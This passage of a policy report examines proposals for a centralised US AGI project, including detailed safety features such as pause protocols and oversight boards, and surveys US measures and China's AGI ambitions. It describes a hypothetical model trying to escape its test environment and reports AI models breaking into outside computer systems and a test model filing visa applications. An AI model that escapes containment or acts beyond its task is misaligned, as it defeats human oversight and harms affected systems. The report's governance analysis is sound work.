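Aschenbrenner would move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site, vet and monitor them closely, and restrict their freedom to leave. Harris and Harris would put data centres far from cities and staff them with vetted contractors. They also reported that a large fraction of researchers at the leading laboratories are Chinese nationals, which they treated mainly as a security risk. If the programme excluded these researchers, it could lose some of its best people, and some of them might take their skills to China.

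The project also could not stay hidden, as the early Manhattan Project did. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much electricity to conceal. Spreading it over several states would not solve the problem, because intelligence specialists thought the communication links between the sites would be too vulnerable. The government could at best hide what happened inside, and China would still have time to speed up its own work or try to disrupt the American project.

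Chessen and Martell thought that trying to restrict AGI knowledge would fail, because the basic methods had spread around the world since 2017. This is true of the general methods, but a laboratory can still protect a model's weights or a new training technique. Their argument about public trust is stronger. By their count, nuclear power had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, and they attributed much of the public's fear of it to its association with secret weapons work. A secret military AGI project could make people equally suspicious of ordinary AI.

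### Who would be in charge?

Aschenbrenner argued that a company's chief executive should not control superintelligence, just as one should not control nuclear weapons. He trusted the government's courts, laws and traditions more than the internal rules of AI companies. He also wanted Congress to know about the project, unlike the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, and suggested that the Senate confirm key officials.

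The memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project proposes putting a general in charge of the Washington cluster, as in Operation Warp Speed. The general would report to the president's AI adviser, and a six-month steering committee would report directly to the president. This short chain of command would make quick decisions easier, but the memo says little about who could stop a bad decision.

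Harris and Harris were more worried about this, fearing that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Most of the specialists they consulted also doubted that the government could run such a fast-moving project from day to day. They therefore proposed limiting the Energy Department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. Several people would have to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because people in both government and the laboratories had complained that company policy teams filter what officials hear. If an AI became very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to consult it alone.

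### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse worked out such checks in much greater detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She took no position on whether the government should take over AGI development, but asked how it could reduce the danger if it did. She noted that the Defense Production Act might let the president reserve the necessary chips for the project and compel companies to accept contracts. No other company could then train a frontier model, even though the government had not formally nationalised any. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

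She announced four priorities for the project but described only three. The first is to keep assessing how hard it is to align AI, meaning to make it behave as its developers intend. A second is to remain able to abandon the race if nobody can build AGI safely. A third is to plan from the start for what happens after the project succeeds, including how to use its advantage without resorting to violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty.

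Her seven safety features would work as follows:

1. Information escalation. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increase a model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings use a channel modelled on CRITIC, an intelligence system from 1959. In its first year it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees can also bring a safety dispute to an expert panel through a representative who hides their identity.
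2. Pause protocols. Any technical employee can stop a training run at once, but a longer pause needs more senior approval. Work also stops at set checkpoints, such as before training begins and before staff start using the model. To continue, the team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.
3. Board oversight. Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid large training runs and risky uses of a model inside the project. The most consequential decisions need a supermajority. The board judges technical safety and leaves strategy to others.
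4. Audit and risk monitoring. An audit team checks whether the project follows its own rules and whether the rules are good enough. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It doesn't manage the risks it estimates, so it has less reason to play them down.
5. A geopolitics division. Its analysts track China's progress and prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of a model and an attempted coup inside the project. They work apart from the people building AGI, who might want to exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
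6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but forbidden computing leaves no such physical trace. The checks may therefore have to be in the chips, which could refuse to run without a licence or to join a large cluster.
7. An automated research plan. The board approves limits on how much authority AI researchers receive and how far they may speed up the work. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The plan also sets out safety research for the AI to do.

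Suppose an engineer notices that a half-trained model is trying to break out of its test environment. She calls the colleague on duty, who stops the run. He has had no contact with the model while on duty, so it could not have persuaded him to ignore her. Within an hour she explains her decision to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board decides whether to restart the run. The president could also order a halt, but only through the person on duty, because the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

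Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that a saboteur could misuse this system, but the need for approval after the first hour limits the damage. She also saw an advantage in having only one project. A company may lower its safety standards when a less careful competitor gets ahead, and a single project would have no domestic competitor. It would still have a foreign competitor, and fear of China would be the reason for creating the project.

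Her rules would probably stop the project at some point. She wrote that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, and that the project should accept the resulting delay. A president who had started the project to beat China might not accept it. She regarded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members make binding safety rules, as perhaps the closest model for the board's powers. President Trump dismissed one of those members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. If the president could also dismiss members of the AGI board, the board could stop the project only if he let it.

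## What has the US government set up so far?

By December 2026 the US government had announced no programme to build AGI. It had a science programme that officials compare to the Manhattan Project, a voluntary system for reviewing new models, a safety accord with six companies and a temporary task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The closest thing to an AGI programme was a clause in a proposed amendment to the defence bill, but the clause would only require a study.

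### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department leads the mission, and its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

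Most of the work centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for researchers that combines:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades
- *foundation models* for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field
- AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as planning and running a simulation
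- robotic laboratories and production equipment that AI can direct

Suppose a team needs an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor. A model trained on decades of measurements generates 1,000 candidates. An AI agent simulates them on a supercomputer and picks the best 20, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests those. The results go back into the training data, so the next candidates should be better.

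The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories provide much of the mission's computing, data and equipment. Several, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as Manhattan Project sites. The energy secretary runs the mission within the department, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Companies and universities can join through research agreements.

Trump gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department then had until 21 August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. Its first annual report to the president was due on 24 November.

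An executive order cannot provide new money, so the mission depends on what Congress approves. Agencies had committed $5 billion by July 2026, which is a large sum for research. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be about 4 percent of the $124 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. It is also less than 1 percent of what the four largest cloud and internet companies planned to invest in 2026.

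The order does not mention AGI. A model that predicts how metals behave under radiation can be very useful without being able to write a contract or plan a military campaign. The mission might help AI developers indirectly, for example by improving chips. A future president could perhaps use its secure computers for an AGI project, but that would need a new decision and far more computing power.

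Tooze's objection that commercial AI has little in common with the atomic bomb is therefore a good criticism of the mission's rhetoric but a weaker criticism of its research. The government owns laboratories and data that AI companies lack, and private investors have less reason to pay for basic science than for a popular chatbot.

### The Harrigan amendment

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed the study in an amendment to the House version of the annual defence bill, filed in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer assess the value of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI or other highly advanced AI. The study would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, emergency plans and defences against Chinese spies. Aschenbrenner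 and the Harris brothers tried to answer much the same questions. Craig Martell, who argued for an open, civilian programme, once held the post that would conduct the study.

The amendment defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. This definition is less demanding than the Commission's.

A second part of the amendment could help fill the gap that Lovely found in the Commission's evidence. A new team at the Pentagon would track China's progress towards AGI and advanced military AI. It would write classified assessments at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, recording who runs them, what supplies they depend on and when they might succeed. Congress would then have evidence to work from instead of an assumption, although the public could not check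 it. The team would concentrate on military and intelligence uses, so it might learn less about the private companies that build China's best models.

After a member files an amendment, the House Rules Committee decides whether it reaches a vote, and the House and Senate must then agree on a single bill for the president to sign. It is unclear whether Harrigan's amendment passed these stages, so it counts here only as a proposal. Even if it became law, it would neither fund nor authorise an AGI project.

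A study would be cheap, and it would force the Pentagon to answer questions that the Commission left open. The main risk is that officials in Beijing could read a Pentagon study of a secret AGI project as a sign that Washington is preparing to race.

### Reviewing models before release

The government has gone further in examining the models that companies build. The immediate reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed its release and first shared a preview with about 150 important organisations in cyber defence so they could fix the flaws before hackers found them.

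On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced AI models. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. As Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) explains, the NSA runs a classified test of how well a model can hack and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days.

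An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let laboratories take part without delaying their releases.

Some critics thought the order demanded too much, and others too little. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a company could refuse to hand over its model but could not refuse the label, which comes from a secret test it cannot contest. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who said companies could not be trusted to act responsibly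 without oversight.

The administration finished the detailed rules by early August but kept them confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the test results or say which companies had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

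*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the system had become "de facto" licensing by October. Officially it cannot be licensing, because a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Still, a company that wants federal contracts may find a voluntary request from the NSA hard to refuse. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much pressure there is while the rules remain secret. Conner also asked whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This could matter for Britain, because Altman wants developers to work closely with both the British and American safety institutes.

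Through the review, the government learns early what a model can do, but it gets no share in the model and no say in how the company trains the next one.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside computer systems that summer. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

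They promised four layers of checks, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure they do not get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
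4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a coding model starts to look for passwords it does not need, the monitoring software should raise an alarm. If it does not, the internal team or the auditor should find the fault, and the board committee should then insist on a repair. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common test. It also has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports.

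Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The administration argues that regulation could slow American companies down and that existing civil and criminal law can deal with wrongdoing.

President Biden got similar pledges from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told the journalist David Sanger that the administration knew even then that voluntary promises would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) also noted that, by comparison, drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. But he found one improvement on 2023, which is that the companies have now agreed to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to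 raise the alarm.

The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first board reviews by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has done what it agreed to do, but not whether its controls work.

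### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its name comes from his 29 September order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows. The Force coordinates policy. It will not be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator, chairs it. He and three vice chairs divide the work, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, report:

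| Leader | Other post | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Putting the accord into practice, with the national cyber director |
| Emil Michael | Defence undersecretary for research and engineering | A system through which laboratories warn the government of hacks and other incidents |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
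| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or 12 February if counted from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter. The administration may extend the Force or move its work to a permanent agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the charter.

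The White House has not announced a budget for the Force or given it new legal powers. Its charter limits it to recommending improvements under existing authority and leaves the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department's task force coordinates investigations and is the Force's main contact there, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

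After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a company that ignored the warning. The charter does include the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes. Such a requirement would strengthen the warning.

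Clayton defended the Force's mission by saying "the risk of not being first is high". He expects discussions with companies to produce safeguards, much as financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. The banking example only partly supports him, because those regulators could punish a bank that refused to cooperate.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

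### What the midterm elections changed

From January 2027, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents in both houses of Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. Democrats will also have more influence over the Genesis Mission's funding.

The Democrats will find it harder to pass binding rules against Trump's wishes. Two days after the vote, Novak gave them at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with 2 Senate races and 25 House races undecided. Even if they won all of those, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need Republican help.

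The election does not seem to have brought an AGI programme closer. The Democrats who criticised the accord and the Force wanted enforceable safeguards, and Trump wants private companies to stay in charge of development. A national programme would need large sums from Congress and a president willing to take more control.

The table compares the five measures with four features of the more centralised proposals: public money for training frontier models, government ownership, central command and secrecy.

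| Measure | Public money for training frontier models | Government ownership | Central command | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | No; it pays for scientific models and research | Partly: the government owns the laboratories, but the order does not settle who owns new inventions | Yes, for the science programme only | Partly: security rules and vetting for users |
| Harrigan amendment (proposal) | No; it would require a study | None, though the study would consider a project led by the Pentagon | None yet; the study would examine a chain of command | High for the project under study |
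| Pre-release review | No | No | No; the NSA decides which models qualify but does not direct development | High: a classified test and confidential rules |
| White House accord | No | No | No; each company runs its own controls | Partly: the text is public, but audits need not be |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | No | No; it coordinates agencies and does not run laboratories | Partly: the White House has released few details |

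## Is China trying to build AGI?

"China" can mean the government in Beijing or the companies that build the models, and what either announces may differ from what it spends money on. Helberg did not make these distinctions when he claimed that China is racing towards AGI. The state's plans, the companies' ambitions and the spending each need their own evidence.

### What the state has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the country's long-term goals in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three stages:

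| Deadline | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world overall and be its main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

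One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. The figures in these goals all measure the size of an industry, and officials still use such measures. In March 2026 the head of China's planning commission, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries by 2030 (AI Safety in China, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026).

Some of the 2017 plan's research goals sound closer to AGI. One is to create intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but this refers to "blended" intelligence, in which people and machines work on a problem together. Another is a theory of what DigiChina's translators call "common AI". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates what appears to be the same phrase as "general artificial intelligence", and concludes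 that the Party's idea of the technological frontier has always included AGI. The phrase seems too little to support that conclusion, since it is one item in a long list of research topics that also includes quantum AI processors.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. In CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the State Council tells provinces and ministries to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. The instructions extend to crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear whether these are percentages of people, companies or something else, which will make it easier for officials to say they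 have met the targets.

AI Plus calls for research along several technical paths and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, both of which would be useful for an AGI project. Still, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that the policy "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence", but also described its ambitions as going well beyond immediate applications.

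Local governments have started to copy the targets. Chongqing's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), adopts the 90 percent figure and adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy". These targets give officials there good reason to put AI agents into factories and offices, and much less reason to spend money on AGI.

### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

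China's national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan contains the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates this as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

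Whether the 2026 plan's mention of AGI is new depends on how 通用人工智能 is translated. Luong pointed out that in official documents the term need not mean human-level AI. If it already meant AGI in 2017, as the Jamestown Foundation assumes, Beijing has included AGI in its plans for nine years without emphasising it much. If it meant general-purpose AI then, it may still mean that. But the people who drafted the 2026 plan surely knew what American companies mean by AGI, so the term may carry more of that meaning than it did before ChatGPT.

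The verb is also cautious. Trivium China, a firm that advises businesses on Chinese policy, suggested that Beijing either is not yet convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, similarly found that the wording implied neither a near-term deadline nor confidence in any one approach.

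A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the plan's phrase on AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Some other goals are more definite, such as the target of 500,000 new base stations for an improved version of 5G in Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*. In the plan's list of frontier research, the entry on AI covers chips, basic software, new model designs and the study of how models reach their answers, but does not mention AGI. The entry on brain science, however, ends with a plan to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is stronger than "explore", but this goal has no date or budget and shares its entry with brain diseases and the monitoring of nerve activity.

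The half-sentence on AGI in the five-year plan is some way from a decision to race, but it can still matter. Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' incentives, so a laboratory that wants money for AGI research can now quote national policy in its application.

Commentators disagree about how prominent AI is in the plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese companies are doing. AI Safety in China counted 30 mentions of AI and thought it was clearly more important than in the previous plan. Both can be right, because the plan's new material on AI is mostly about productive uses, whereas the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research.

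### The case that Beijing wants AI everywhere

Kyle Chan's testimony of April 2026 is the clearest statement of this view. Chan told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will boost many industries and services. In his account, Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running other races:

- Efficiency. Developers try to get more out of each chip. One method is to divide a model into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each word. Another is to store the model's numbers less precisely, so that they take up less memory.
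- Adoption. Companies give models away so that developers around the world build on them, and then sell related services.
- Physical integration. Companies put AI into cars, phones, drones and robots, where China's factories give it an advantage. The robot maker Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped to set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

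Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March, makes the same argument with many of the same examples, so the two should count as roughly one piece of evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly found that the five-year plan prioritises the broad use of practical applications. The Wire China reported that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent, and that it was unclear whether top leaders considered it desirable. If so, these views are better evidence than any official plan, because a government is unlikely to spend heavily on a crash programme for something it considers distant. But they could change quickly if a new model frightened the leadership.

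Chan's argument has a weakness that he partly acknowledges. Chinese companies economise because they lack chips and capital as well as because Beijing wants practical uses, so their behaviour today is a poor guide to what they would do with ten times as many chips. Efficiency is also compatible with pursuing AGI, because a developer that halves the cost of training can spend the savings on a model twice as large. Even robots and agents could contribute to a system that does most of what people do. Chan's evidence shows that Beijing prioritises practical uses, but it cannot show that Beijing would reject AGI.

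### The case that Beijing wants AGI as well

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that the Party has combined spreading AI and building AGI in "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power", and that Beijing does not see a choice between them. The article predates the five-year plan, and the new phrase about general AI gives its argument some support. Spreading AI through the economy could also help a later AGI effort, since companies with many users earn money and collect data. But "single" and "state-directed" are strong words for an industry in which several private companies compete.

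The clearest official support for something called AGI comes from outside the main national plans. Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to a booklet on the World Robot Conference's website, he started special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 the institute and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a wider training programme that Zhu had started. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, an AI character that looks like a little girl, which it describes as the world's first general intelligent agent. Beijing's city government mentioned Tong Tong in its annual work report.

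Parts of the Chinese state support research by people who openly want to build general AI. This shows that AGI has some official backing, but it is much weaker evidence of a race. Key laboratories are a common way to organise research in China, and private companies build the country's leading models.

The House Select Committee on the CCP emphasises a different ambition, concluding in 2026 that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack", from the machines that make chips to the applications people use. It cited a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi Jinping called on China to master core technologies and build a system of hardware and software that it controls. The committee believes the aim is to strengthen the military, resist foreign pressure and keep important technologies under the Party's control.

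This reading of Xi is plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether China is trying to build AGI. A government that wanted AGI would need its own chips, but so would one that wanted AI in every hospital and feared that the US might cut off its chip supply. US export controls are enough to justify that fear.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies talk about achieving AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the Brookings article mentions DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The article calls them exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than the American industry does. But both companies are important. DeepSeek's R1 did more than any other model to alarm Washington, and developers around the world build on Alibaba's Qwen models.

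Liang's statements about AGI do not show that the Chinese government plans to build it. OpenAI has described AGI as its goal for years, yet the US government still has no programme to build it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Party has more power over Chinese companies than the White House has over American ones. It could adopt a company's goal as its own and give orders accordingly, but its ability to do so is not evidence that it has.

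Advocates of an American programme could reply that the distinction doesn't matter, because Beijing could probably take control of AGI built by a private Chinese company. This is a fair point, so the case for a race does not depend on AGI appearing in a government plan. But the resources of individual companies then matter more, because a company without state backing has to pay for its own attempt.

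### What gets the money

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compared this with Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times as much. Alibaba's money has to cover cloud services for ordinary customers as well as research. A company with this budget could still sincerely want to build AGI, but it would have trouble outspending its American rivals.

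The state has also set up a $138 billion national venture capital fund. One of its key targets is robotics and other "embodied" AI, so the full sum can't be counted as funding for a Manhattan Project to build frontier models.

Chan does use the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" for one Chinese effort, the attempt to build a largely self-sufficient chip industry. That effort has several features missing from the evidence on AGI. Huawei coordinates a group of chip factories and equipment makers, the government supports the companies that build chipmaking machines, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech also applied the phrase "extraordinary measures" to AI and quantum technology. But in Euclera's translation, which has "unconventional measures", the sentence covers chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.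 AI comes in the next section, which does not repeat the phrase.

The planners did not say what the measures would be. Trivium China found a clue in *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's main training school, which gave American examples of unconventional methods. These included the subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act and "Project Genesis", presumably the Genesis Mission. The US and China are now each using the other's programmes to justify their own.

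Beijing's policy on foreign chips also suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. After Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200, an advanced but older chip, Beijing limited imports to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. It was apparently willing to slow down its AI developers for the sake of the chip industry. If China's leaders thought that AGI was close and would decide the balance of power, they should want every good chip they could get. The House Select Committee describes a more flexible policy, in which Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could bring in more than 400,000 chips. It quotes Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Taken together, these accounts suggest that the government is trying to balance the needs of its AI companies and its chip industry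 because it wants both to be strong.

### Signs of a crash programme

A secret programme would not appear in public plans, so outsiders have to look for signs it could hardly avoid leaving. Sources from 2026 give at least partial evidence on several of these.

| Sign | What a crash programme would probably involve | What the sources describe |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated compute | One project gets most of the country's best chips | ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly use separate data centres in Southeast Asia for advanced chips |
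| Secrecy | Leading laboratories stop publishing models and methods | Many still publish model weights and detailed technical reports |
| State takeover | Officials merge the laboratories or choose their research goals | Private companies compete, but Beijing puts pressure on them to use Chinese chips |
| Emergency spending | Large state funds go to training frontier models | The large state efforts are in chips, robotics and the use of AI |

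ByteDance's project in Malaysia involves about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the House Select Committee. Malaysia is a strange place for a secret national programme, because a foreign government has legal power over the site and American pressure could close it. The evidence on state control is more mixed. Beijing clearly can interfere in Chinese laboratories' work, and it has done so to promote self-reliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) noted that Chinese leaders had pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but had not yet applied the same pressure to how they train their models.

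Some of these signs are worth more than others. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that China has a secret crash programme. She then reads a set of public plans that focus on using AI. She would certainly expect such plans if there were no programme, but Beijing would probably publish much the same plans to hide one. If she puts the chance of seeing them at 100 percent without a programme and 90 percent with one, her estimate hardly moves:

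(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18, or 18 percent

Open publication should affect her estimate more, because a government running a secret programme would have a strong reason to stop it. Suppose she learns that the leading laboratories still publish their work, instead of learning about the plans. If she thinks the chance of this is 90 percent without a programme but only 30 percent with one, her estimate falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. The numbers are invented, and 30 percent may be too low, since a laboratory could publish its older models and keep its best one secret. But the example shows why the laboratories' behaviour is more useful evidence than official silence about AGI, which is weak evidence in either direction.

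A Chinese programme would also be hard to hide completely, since the electricity problem that Harris and Harris described for an American cluster should apply here too. Reporters have already uncovered a secret project in Beijing's chip programme, long before it could produce chips for sale. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that Western governments refuse to sell to China. However, outsiders can't know how many similar projects reporters have missed.

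I think Beijing wants to lead in AI and is keeping the option of AGI open, while some of China's best companies want to build AGI with their own money. The published evidence does not support Helberg's claim that China as a whole is racing towards it. But much of that evidence dates from the spring of 2026, and the government already has influence over the country's laboratories, so it could change course within months. The earliest warning might be a change in what the laboratories publish. A single company that stops releasing its model weights may want customers to pay, but a commercial explanation would be much harder to believe if several stopped within a few weeks and began moving their chips to shared sites.

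## How far behind are China's best models?

In autumn 2026, the best Chinese models were about six or seven months behind the best American ones on broad tests of ability. Other figures published that year include "weeks", 3 percent, eight months and nine months. Some measure different abilities, and some express roughly the same gap in different units.

### Counting the months

The longest continuous record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. The scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

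To convert scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. The lag is the time between the two dates. Epoch AI treats scores within 1 point of each other as equal.

On 20 April 2026, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The best American models had been at about that level until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. China was therefore five months behind when Kimi K2.6 came out. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better Chinese model arrived. The lag is always shortest just after a Chinese release, which is also when journalists are most likely to write about it.

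Between 2023 and the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

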